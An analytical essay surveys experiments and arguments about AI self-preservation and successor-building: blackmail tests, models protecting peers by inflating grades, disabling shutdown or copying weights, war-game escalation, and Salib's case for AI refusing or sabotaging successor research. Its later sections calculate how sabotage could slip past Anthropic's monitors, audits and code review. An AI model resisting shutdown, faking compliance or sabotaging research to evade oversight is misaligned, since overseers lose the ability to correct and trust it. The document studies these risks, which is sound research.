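A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In 500 further runs of the blackmail scenario, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before acting.

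| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

Anthropic infers that its main results may underestimate how often the models would misbehave in more realistic situations. That would follow if believing the situation was real made a model more likely to blackmail. But the researchers didn't control what the models believed, and a model's stated belief may differ from its actual belief. A model already inclined to blackmail might also be more likely to describe the situation as real.

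The added notice, a few sentences that asked the model to think about its situation, seems to have removed most of the blackmail by itself. Without the notice, the model blackmailed the executive in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on the version. With it, the rate would be at most 30%, even if the model blackmailed the executive in every run where it reached no conclusion. This is a good reason not to treat any of these rates as a fixed property of the model.

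### Models that protect other models

An AI might have more reason to wait if other AIs would protect it or its successor. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to grade another AI's work or manage files that included the other AI's weights. Following the instructions would lead to the other AI's shutdown or the loss of its weights. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal.

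All eight models protected the other AI at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some models protected the other AI only when they didn't expect monitoring. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when it had a good history with the other AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and refusing to do the work.

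The researchers varied the history between the two AIs and summarised it as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten. The models protected trusted partners most, but they also protected partners that had been uncooperative.

Models also disabled their own shutdown more often when another AI was present. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 1% of runs when it was alone, but in 31% on average with another AI. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included a concern that the other AI would "lose its partner." The 1% figure supports DeepMind's finding that recent models seldom try to save themselves unless the prompt encourages it. It also suggests that a company testing each model alone could miss this behavior.

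*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the models and 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. The direction of the results held in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it repeated its Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the model that customers use.

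The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to other AIs in particular. The researchers replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and kept everything else the same. They found no significant difference between the two cases in the four models they tested, but a modest preference for AIs could have gone unnoticed. If two groups of 50 runs each have a true rate of about 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 20 points between them.

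Still, the result makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. Song's team had listed several others, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. A model that treats getting any colleague dismissed as harmful might act this way. Such a broad idea of harm would be a weak basis for the alliances between AI generations that worry Carlsmith, because the same model might also refuse to harm people. But it would be a problem for a company that used one AI to decide whether to shut down another.

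In every scenario, the other AI was a colleague or a stranger and did not threaten to take the model's place. A model that protects a colleague might not protect its own successor, or might grade it unfairly low to delay the replacement. Researchers could test this with the same grading task by telling the model that giving the other AI a good grade would lead to the model's own retirement.

It is unclear whether more capable models will protect other models more. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the smaller models generally did so more often than the larger ones. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so. Confusion alone seems unlikely to explain Kimi K2.5's misbehavior, because in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead.

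The replication cites a recent incident as a sign that AIs may also help one another outside staged tests. While attacking the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's internal agents built an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help other agents. But helping another agent with its work is different from saving it from shutdown, and agents that share a task have an ordinary reason to cooperate.

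### Ways to object, and offers

Salib and Goldstein's argument implies that a model would resist replacement less often if it had something to gain by cooperating. Anthropic's blackmail scenario can't test this, since it offered the models nothing and closed off every honest way to object. Anthropic reports that current models generally preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when they had any. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior in the protection experiment is consistent with this, since it argued that the other AI deserved an appeal before its shutdown and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the decision.

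The guarantee of survival in the leak scenario is the closest thing to an offer in these experiments. It was a weak incentive, because the model would keep its place whether or not it leaked the documents. A better offer would depend on what the model did. For example, researchers could tell a model that faces replacement that a person will read its objection before the shutdown, or that they will fund a cause of its choice if it cooperates. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of being heard, they would need to compare runs with both offers, runs with only the chance to object, and runs with neither.

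The model would also have to believe the offer. A model that doubts an email about its successor's priorities has as much reason to doubt an email promising it payment. And if it concluded that the situation was a test, its acceptance would show little about what it would accept in a real one.

### Simulated nuclear crises

War games give models more options and an opponent that can respond. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

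On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the more aggressive side usually gained territory. At the nuclear levels, an action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model intended.

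Nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield in 95% of the games, but all-out attacks occurred only three times. Gemini chose one of them. The other two were accidents, in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of attack or threat and the rules raised it to the maximum.

Gemini attacked in a scenario about the fear of a first strike. The briefing told each side that the enemy was preparing a massive attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn because, it wrote, the "window for preemptive action is closing." It also wrote that GPT-5.2 had been using nuclear weapons more and more aggressively, so Gemini's attack was probably not the first nuclear strike of the game. Claude read the same kind of briefing and noticed that the intelligence reports were only moderately reliable. It began by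 offering to return all forces to their original positions, then gradually increased pressure and won.

The briefing nearly requires a preemptive attack, so Claude's restraint is more surprising than Gemini's attack. It also supports Betts's point that preemption by states is rare partly because leaders can seldom be sure what an enemy is preparing.

### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline, set between turns 12 and 20, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The other nine had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. Payne scored each action on a scale that the models couldn't see. Returning to the original positions scored 0, a first limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

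| Model | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when games had a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used them in all eight games and won six. If the deadline had no effect, a difference this large in nuclear use would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

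The deadline may still not be the cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the briefing included the line "all options must be considered." Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of stakes. To separate them, researchers would have to run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

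On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This resembles the best plan in the waiting model for an AI that knows when its opportunity will end. But in the earlier tournaments of repeated games, Google's model became more ruthless as the end grew more likely, while OpenAI's did not. The games and models were different, so neither result supports a general rule about how language models respond to a short future.

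In another game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, one turn before the end. An accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional weapons. This looks like a treacherous turn, but GPT-5.2 may not have planned it. It was losing territory and the deadline was close, so a player that preferred restraint until restraint meant defeat could also have attacked then. Payne leaves open whether the deception was intentional.

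### Expected loss of power, and the absence of concessions

Some of the open-ended games were about a declining power and a rising challenger, which is the closest match to the situation of an AI that expects a stronger successor. In every one of these games, Payne found the argument for acting before the balance of power shifted. When Claude played the rising side, it wrote that this was its decisive moment. When it played the declining side, it argued that backing down would invite challenges everywhere.

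The models may largely have been repeating their briefings. Claude said its scenario explicitly told it that the opportunity might not come again. The briefing also warned the declining power that weakness would speed up its decline. That decline was mainly in the scenario's text. Under the rules Payne describes, forces shrank through combat, not over time, so a model that waited didn't become weaker. The games therefore show that models readily write the kind of argument political scientists would expect, but not whether they would correctly calculate what they would lose by waiting.

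GPT-5.2 mostly held back when given the same story about decline. Its most extreme actions in these games scored between 175 and 450, and it lost all three games. An expected loss of power did not make it attack as it did under a deadline.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return to the original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave them little reason to concede. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, and the players couldn't negotiate a division that left both better off. In the bargaining model, peace is attractive because war is destructive, but destruction counted for little in these games because a player won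 by holding territory, not by keeping its army intact.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive only a quarter of the time. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and human experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. An AI that learned what to expect from humans partly through writing about war might overestimate their aggression, and in an assurance game that could be enough to make it attack.

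### From one decision to a lasting goal

An AI that waits for an opportunity must keep the same goal for months or years, through further training. The models in Anthropic's experiments usually got their goal from the instructions and acted on it within the same scenario. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents under each of eight goals, including pairs of opposites, though the rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy. This suggests that the model was carrying out the role in its instructions. The kind of misaligned AI that Carlsmith describes would have the same goal in every task and might ignore the role.

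The same caution applies to *SchemeArena*, which gave its agents their long-term goals. Those goals had a large effect on the agents' behavior, but the results don't show how likely training is to produce such goals.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* offers a little evidence about which behaviors persist through training. The researchers tested published copies of OLMo-3-7B, a small model, from after each of its three later training stages. The total of the rates for four ways of protecting another AI changed little, from 16.3 points to 17.5 and then 15.1. But attempts to copy the other AI's weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while pretending to comply under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

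A developer who measured only copied weights would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem. The tendency to protect others seems to have lasted in a less visible form, though one small model may not be typical. A tendency to protect others also isn't yet a goal of the model's own. To look for such a goal, researchers could also test the model at each stage on unrelated tasks, with no goal in the instructions, and see whether it kept steering towards the same result.

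## AI systems that help build their successors, and what developers promise them

The models in those experiments learned about a successor from a briefing or an invented email, but models at AI companies now help build real successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure, the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, is probably a little low because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and counts automatically generated code as not Claude's. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

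In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports newer figures from a filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times for the typical engineer, and Anthropic said even that almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Part of the jump may come from comparing a typical engineer with an average, which a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise.

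Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the research was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at the "leads" level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

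All of these figures come from Anthropic, which based the research index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

People still choose most of the research directions. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

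Some of Claude's work bears directly on what its successors will be like. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But an AI with its own goals would have had an interest in the outcome of that research.

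### Why an AI might not want a better AI

Salib, who wrote about AI rights with Goldstein, thinks a misaligned AI might refuse to help build its successor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the usual case for fearing AI, which combines Bostrom's two theses about goals with the claim that alignment is hard. If those premises make a powerful AI dangerous to the humans who build it, they also make a more powerful AI dangerous to the AI that builds it.

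Suppose an AI that makes paperclips trains a stronger system using a copy of its own reward rule. If the rule rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the first AI has built a better competitor for the same metal. The two could instead share a rule that counts every paperclip, but training may not produce the goal the rule describes. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes, because bending earned the reward. The second may discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. It would then make more paperclips without bending any metal, which would be a disaster for the first AI.

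This kind of error is called goal misgeneralization, and researchers have produced it in simple systems. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarcer than chests. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys it could, even though half of them were useless.

Salib argues that an AI's learned goal is spread across billions of parameters, so the AI couldn't copy it into a successor unless it could first interpret those parameters. A human who wants to pass on a goal at least knows roughly what it is. The AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but Salib expects many AIs to have goals that refer to themselves, since training usually rewards a system for what that system does. An AI that wants to be the one bending metal would only create competitors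 by copying itself. Copying would not cause this problem for an AI that wants digits of pi, no matter who computes them.

An AI could also run faster on better hardware without changing its parameters. Salib accepts that this is less risky for the AI, but he thinks it might have to build something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running very fast might develop different priorities. Critics find this the weakest part of his argument, because an AI could rent more computers or look for faster algorithms that it could prove had no effect on its goal.

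An AI could change itself in small steps and stop if its goal began to drift, which looks safer than building a new system from scratch. In a forum discussion of the paper, Salib answered that once the goal had drifted, the AI would want to keep the new one. He said the AI might foresee the drift just before it happened, but he doubted this unless it could rigorously monitor the relevant parameters.

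### Which ability comes first

In Salib's account, whether an AI holds back from building a more capable successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor to itself. An AI that learned to align successors before learning to improve them could improve them as far as possible without stopping. An AI that recognised the danger first would stop and work on alignment.

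Salib thinks the second order is much more likely, because recognising the danger seems to be the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the risk that an AI faces from its own successor. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

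Anthropic's figures don't appear to level off. They count against the prediction only if Claude has the kind of goal Salib has in mind, because a model with no lasting goal of its own loses nothing if a successor replaces it. Claude also doesn't decide whether Anthropic trains another model. If a misaligned model refused to help, it would attract attention and probably be retrained, and the company would give the work to another model or to people. Current models' willingness to do this work is therefore mild evidence that they lack such goals, but a cautious misaligned model would be willing too.

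Contrary to Salib, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any aim. It describes an AI that has learned to edit its own weights, or to design a new AI that is much easier to understand. An AI that could do either would have solved much of the problem that Salib thinks would hold it back, so the dispute is largely about how soon AIs will be able to do so.

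### The race between AIs

A misaligned AI that couldn't align a successor might still build one because another company's AI may go ahead if it refuses. Human developers reason similarly about their competitors.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose an AI expects 40% of full value for its goal if nobody builds a successor. It expects 90% from a successor that shares its goal and nothing from one that doesn't. The AI should then build only if it thinks the successor is more than 44% likely to share its goal. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a competitor will build a hostile system if the AI holds back, and that the AI's own successor would arrive first and prevent this. Refusing is then worth only 8%, and the AI should build if its successor has more than about a 9% chance of sharing its goal.

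Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at stopping a race. They might show each other their code to check each other's plans, and an AI might predict an exact copy of itself fairly well. At first, there may also be very few AIs able to improve AI, compared with the several dozen human laboratories he estimated in 2024. One could add that people keep racing partly because they aren't sure the danger is real, and that more capable AIs would be less uncertain.

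Companies choose which AIs do the research. They will keep the ones that do it willingly, and training for productive research may favour AIs that believe whatever makes the work easier, including that their methods for aligning a successor are good enough. The first AIs to build successors could then be the ones that care least about keeping their own goals, or that misjudge the risk that a successor won't share them. While humans still decide which models run, I expect this selection to matter more than coordination among AIs, because developers could replace an AI that wanted a pause before it had a chance to coordinate with others.

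### Sabotage and hidden influence

Refusing to help wouldn't protect the AI for long, since people can build a successor without it. Salib suggests that AIs might therefore also obstruct human research by corrupting data, planting bugs, damaging hardware, or producing false results that lead to dead ends. Besides sharing people's fear of a misaligned superintelligence, they would have a motive of their own, the fear of being replaced.

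Salib presents this as a way AIs might save humans from themselves. It is also preventive action, though it need not kill anyone. In the waiting model, sabotage that cut the loss rate from 0.3 to 0.05 would raise the value of an eventual takeover attempt from 0.34 to 0.65. If the AI would lose everything on being discovered, sabotage is worth the risk when the chance of discovery is just under half or lower. If the AI were offered a secure share worth 0.4, the chance would have to be below about 39%.

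An AI could get the same benefit by giving its successors most of its own goal. It would have opportunities to do so, since, according to Rai, Claude generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and reviews code. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors.

An AI that delayed work on its successor would cause slow progress and failed experiments, which a company watches for anyway. If it instead altered the successor's goals, the successor could still be finished on time and score well on every test of ability.

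Either would be hard to find among so much work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000, many of which may have been ordinary mistakes. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so people see about one in every one to two million this way.

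An audit that found no sabotage would be weak reassurance at this scale. If auditors examined 3,000 decisions at random and found no sabotage, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in a thousand. The AI could still be sabotaging up to about a million decisions a month, and if it behaved differently when it expected an audit, it could sabotage more without being detected.

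Code review has limits too. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. If it caught deliberate flaws at the same rate, it would miss a single flaw two times in three, but it would miss all of ten separate flaws less than 2% of the time. A plan that needed only one flaw would therefore be much safer for the AI, and if the reviewer caught that flaw, it might look accidental. A reviewer with the same goal as the AI that wrote the code might not report the flaw at all.

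METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought this was weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research, and add to the danger, well before it fully automated it.

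METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get a passing score rather than acting against their replacements. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of its agents impossible hacking tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's core findings don't include worry about successor models. The agents did have a "successor" of a sort, a second agent that took over organising the work from the one that had started their message board.

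### What Anthropic promises retired models

A developer can also try to make replacement less threatening to a model. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) is partly a response to tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also cites users who value old models, research on those models, and the possibility, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its reasons, that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

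In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't cover experimental models that never reach either stage, or versions of a model from the middle of training. This gap would matter to a scheming model, because it would expect to lose its goal during training.

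Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, to record any preferences it has about future models, and to store the interview with the weights. It did not promise to act on the preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

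A model deciding whether to trust Anthropic could count the pilot in the company's favour. But the requests were easy to grant, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a better product.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the promises as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories by then, and wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Anthropic objects that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Most of that cost presumably comes from serving many users, so running an old model for a few hours a month could be much cheaper.

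### Whether stored weights would satisfy an AI

In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom asks why preservation matters. For a misaligned AI, the answer depends on its goal. An AI that wanted only to avoid deletion would get nearly everything it wanted from having its weights stored securely. But an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi would get nothing while in storage, because stored weights don't compute anything.

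Storage gives the second AI a chance of being run again. A patient AI needn't mind the wait, but its successors might have claimed everything by the time it is revived. Suppose it puts the chance of revival at 5% and expects that a revived copy would get a thousandth of all resources. To an AI whose goal is proportional to resources, the promise is worth 0.00005 of full success. With the satiable goal used earlier, a thousandth of the resources gives half the full value, so the promise is worth 0.025. Both values are far below the 0.34 that the AI could expect from a takeover attempt in the waiting model, though either could matter to an AI whose chances of takeover were poor enough.

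Preserving an AI's weights could even give an AI with a hidden goal a reason not to hold back. Researchers can keep studying the stored weights as their tools improve, and might find a goal that nobody noticed while the model was in use. They could then look for the same goal in its successors.

Anthropic is also exploring ways to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests." That would come closer to what an AI with goals in the world wants, especially if it were a fund that outlasted the AI. But the AI would have to say what it wanted, and the obvious place to do that is the retirement interview. Its own training is over by then, so it has less to fear from honesty. It still has a reason to lie if it expects later models to share its goal, because the people interviewing it are also training those models.
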